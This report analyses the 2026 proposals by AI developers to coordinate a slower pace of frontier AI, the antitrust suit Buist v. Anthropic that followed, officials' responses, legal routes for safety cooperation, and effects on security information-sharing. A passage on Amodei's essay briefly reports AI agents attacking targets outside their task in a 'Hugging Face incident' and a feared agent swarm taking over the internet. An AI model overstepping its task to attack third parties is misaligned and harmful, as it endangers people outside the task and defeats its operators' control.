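The defense bill was the other possible route for the exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee. Lawmakers were still disputing other parts of the bill in November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push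 to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). No public record shows that Congress had agreed on a final text containing the AI exemption.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If it does not pass the exemption by then, either separately or as part of another bill, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

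## The talks of September 2026 on slowing AI, and the lawsuit over them

In September 2026, when Congress had not yet passed the antitrust bill, the leaders of four frontier developers endorsed slower progress in AI. Six days after the first of them spoke, four subscribers sued the companies for conspiracy. Three of the defendants, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also exchange attack warnings through the Frontier Model Forum. Although the suit concerns the pace of development rather than security, it gives their lawyers a new reason to worry about any meeting between rivals.

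### Amodei's essay and the replies

On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. Amodei argued for this because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task in the Hugging Face incident. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

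He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

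Only the second step needs an agreement between competitors, and Amodei called some forms of it "legally challenging". He wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least permit them. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes his request for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

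The other leaders answered the same day. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and committed his company to the first step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and linked it to the standards body he had proposed in July. Two days later, Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work.

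On September 15 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that he saw no need for a waiver and compared the work to airlines cooperating on safety. The work apparently included the planned standards body. He did not say the three companies had agreed to slow down.

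### What the complaint alleges

The subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on September 18 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they live in Florida and California and want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. Their single claim is that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

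The complaint alleges that the companies made their deal "in public", whereas price-fixing suits usually allege a secret one. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no internal documents or confidential witnesses in the complaint. Every fact in it comes from an executive's public statement or a press report. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptances. They also treat the talk of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

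The complaint also describes private contact. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), it alleges that company representatives have met regularly in a working group since July, and that executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement that month acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That part of the account does not mention SpaceXAI, so the case against it depends more on Musk's posts.

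The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for ongoing improvements as well as today's model, so they get less for their money if improvements slow and the price stays the same. In their complaint, they call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They do not claim that their subscriptions became more expensive.

If 10 million people each paid $20 a month, and a jury decided that the slowdown made each month's service worth $1 less, the loss over a year would be $120 million, and triple damages would be $360 million. Each company in a conspiracy can be liable for the whole sum, even if few of the customers were its own. A startup that joined its larger rivals' talks could therefore owe damages based on their sales.

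### What the plaintiffs would have to prove

Everything in the complaint is an allegation until the plaintiffs prove it. They need to show that the companies made an agreement, that it unreasonably restrained competition, and that it harmed or threatens to harm subscribers.

The agreement is the most doubtful part of the plaintiffs' case. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a suit against telephone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories, because similar behavior is not enough to support a claim without facts that suggest an agreement. The *Buist* plaintiffs can also quote the executives, but most of the quotations have an innocent reading.

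| Event | The plaintiffs' reading | What the companies could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei calls for coordinated limits | An offer | He proposed a policy and said parts of it would need government support |
| Musk writes "Dario is right" | An acceptance | He agreed with an opinion and promised nothing |
| Altman commits OpenAI to the first step | An acceptance | That step admits outside evaluators and sets no limit on progress |
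| Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an exemption | OpenAI knew the risk and went ahead | He believed the planned work was already lawful |
| Lehane confirms weeks of joint work | A confirmation of the deal | The work concerned safety, not the pace of development |

The companies can also rely on *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), which protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt other businesses. Much of the September discussion was a request for government action. But *Noerr* would not protect a private deal the companies made while waiting for it.

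Openness may help the companies with a jury. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026), written four months before the suit, observed that a well-advised wrongdoer prefers a secret handshake to a public written agreement. But openness is not a legal defense. The engineers' society that lost its antitrust case in 1978 had printed its ban on competitive bidding in its code of ethics.

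If the plaintiffs proved an agreement to slow down, the companies would be in a weak position, because courts usually condemn output restrictions per se and *Professional Engineers* would bar the companies from arguing that a slower pace was safer. So the complaint does not need to call the safety concerns fake, and according to Stan it does not call them that. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also makes a safety argument. He told the Associated Press that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety, but the court would have no more reason to weigh that argument than the companies'.

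The plaintiffs would also have difficulty proving harm. They concede in their complaint that a deal made in September could not yet have affected products that take months to develop. To win damages, they would eventually have to show how good Claude or ChatGPT would have become without the deal, which nobody can observe. An injunction is easier to justify on this point because it requires only a threatened loss. The plaintiffs argue that the deal has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release models.

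In another recent case, a federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim in a proposed class action by ChatGPT users against Microsoft but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The users alleged that Microsoft had forced OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. *Buist* concerns an alleged agreement between direct competitors, which is a more conventional antitrust claim, so the dismissal does not mean that *Buist* will fail too.

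As far as the public record shows, by early December 2026 no judge had ruled on the merits of *Buist* or allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers. The companies' responses were due on October 14 and 15. The court had scheduled the first case conference for December 23.

### How officials responded

Neither federal antitrust agency had joined the suit, but the officials who spoke about the companies' plans were mostly unsympathetic. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A company could sincerely make both requests if it believed that only a rule binding everyone would work and wanted an agreement in the meantime, but a company that wanted protection from new competitors would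 also make both.

The Trump administration took the second view. Law360 reported that the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. President Trump had already dismissed fears that AI threatens human existence as "a hoax" on September 14. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord with six companies, including all four defendants or their parents, so his administration evidently objected less to shared safety commitments than to a coordinated slowdown.

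The same month, the EU's competition chief argued that competition reduces the risks of AI. Competition does let customers leave a careless developer, but it also gives each developer a reason to release a model before finishing the safety work. Her view matters to American companies because an antitrust exemption from Congress would not protect them from Article 101 if a slowdown affected customers in Europe.

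On December 3 the Justice Department published a nine-page memo on companies' use of AI, but it does little for cooperation between developers. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, says it explains how prosecutors will judge a company's own controls when AI is involved in a crime. Prosecutors may give credit to a program that detects problems early and reports them, even if it fails to prevent every offense. A company could perhaps cite its use of rivals' attack warnings as evidence of a good program. However, the memo creates no new legal obligations, and Smalley's account does not address agreements or exchanges between competitors. Developers still lack an AI equivalent of the 2014 statement on cyber threats.

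### Exemption, guidance or existing law

Amodei wanted a waiver limited to certain conversations, while Altman and Lehane thought that OpenAI could begin without one. The broad exemption that Law360 described goes much further than either position. The positions may differ partly because they concern different activities, since developers can exchange safety methods under existing law much more easily than they can agree on a maximum rate of progress. A waiver from an agency would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing.

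Critics distrust the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A limit on everyone's progress would tend to preserve that lead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". But they do not want to end safety talks, and they propose rules for structuring them until the government provides better leadership.

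The lawyer Evan Miller thinks developers already have several lawful ways to coordinate on safety. Those ways and the proposed ones differ greatly in how well they protect developers against a suit like *Buist*.

| Route | What it offers | Would it stop a customer's suit? |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to sue | No |
| New agency guidelines | An explanation of how the agencies judge cooperation | No |
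| Notice of a research joint venture | The rule of reason and single damages, if the project qualifies | No, but it would lower the stakes |
| Regulation by a state | Immunity, if officials actively supervise the companies | Possibly |
| The 2026 bill | A defense that the companies must prove | Possibly, but not at the outset |
| A law that sets the pace itself | A duty that each company obeys separately | Probably |

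Amodei has moved toward the last of these routes. In September, the second step of his plan was for companies to coordinate with each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, describes that step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. It outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. It also lists steps Anthropic has taken alone. Neither a law nor one company's own decision is an agreement between competitors, so this approach carries much less antitrust risk than the September plan. But it requires Congress to act, and Bloomberg reported in September that the odds of any AI proposal passing by the end of the year were slim.

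Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would be enough. One contributor wanted the agencies to answer requests for business review letters promptly, which would address the complaint that the letters take months. Another argued that guidance is easier than a statute to revise or withdraw when the technology changes. That flexibility is also a drawback for companies that rely on guidance, as they learned from the withdrawals of 2023 and 2024.

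A few answers did not fit this pattern. One expert preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major developers have already shown that safety does not drive their decisions. At least one thought explicit coordination needs an exemption or guidance to avoid a slippery slope. Another opposed an exemption but admitted that not having one "risks chilling procompetitive conduct".

The Chamber asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. The answers are therefore good evidence that antitrust specialists dislike an exemption for joint delays, but little evidence of their views on a narrower exemption for sharing attack warnings or lending security staff. Someone could reasonably oppose the first exemption and support the second. The 2026 bill makes that harder because it contains both, which gives anyone who objects to joint delays a reason to vote against the whole bill.

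### Why a dispute about pace reaches the security teams

Largely the same companies discuss slowing AI development and warn each other about intruders, and some of the same people are likely to be involved in both. A head of security knows when a flaw will delay a model, and a policy chief who negotiates safety standards may also approve the exchange of jailbreaks. Courts do not treat membership in an industry body as proof of a conspiracy, but plaintiffs use meetings to show that competitors had an opportunity to conspire, and then look for statements made there that suggest they did.

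If *Buist* survives the companies' first motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand documents relevant to their claim. Suppose the security chiefs of Labs A and B had a call in August about an intruder who used a flaw in software both labs run. A's chief mentioned that her company would hold back its next model until it had repaired the flaw. B found the same flaw and postponed its own model a week later. Each lab had a good reason to wait, and neither promised the other anything. A plaintiff's lawyer who read the notes of the call would still see two competitors discussing a delay and then both delaying.

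The 2015 Act would protect the warning from antitrust liability, but it doesn't clearly prevent a court from ordering the companies to hand over their notes. A lawyer's presence on the call doesn't make a conversation with a rival confidential either. A judge can restrict who sees sensitive records, including descriptions of unrepaired flaws, but every law firm and expert witness that receives a copy gives attackers another place to steal them from.

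Companies that expect to hand over their records in a lawsuit tend to write less down and meet less often. The formal exchange of malicious addresses would probably continue, but the informal help that a developer with weak security needs most is easier to give up. A lawyer might advise against an unscheduled call between engineers, the loan of an incident responder, or the admission of a new member whose discretion is untested.

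A few habits would reduce the risk without ending the talks:

- Different people handle security exchanges and discussions of pace or standards.
- Each security call has a written agenda and a short record of what the participants discussed.

- If someone raises a delay, the others say that each company will decide for itself and move on.

The first of these is difficult for a startup, where one person may run security, talk to officials and help decide when a model is ready. The startup could send an outside consultant to the standards discussions instead.

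### Whether cooperation has shrunk

No public evidence shows that developers have shared less about security since September. Company lawyers' caution is well documented, but the accounts predate the suit, so *Buist* cannot have caused the caution they describe. The Chamber's contributor who mentioned a chilling effect was describing a general risk and gave no example.

Since the suit, the companies have continued to cooperate publicly on the White House Accord, the Forum's jailbreak scale and the planned standards body. This is only weak evidence that they still cooperate on security, because their engineers could stop calling each other while the public work continues.

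The Forum could settle much of the question by publishing how many warnings its members exchanged each month before and after September 18. A drop would still need careful interpretation, because the number also depends on how many attacks members noticed.
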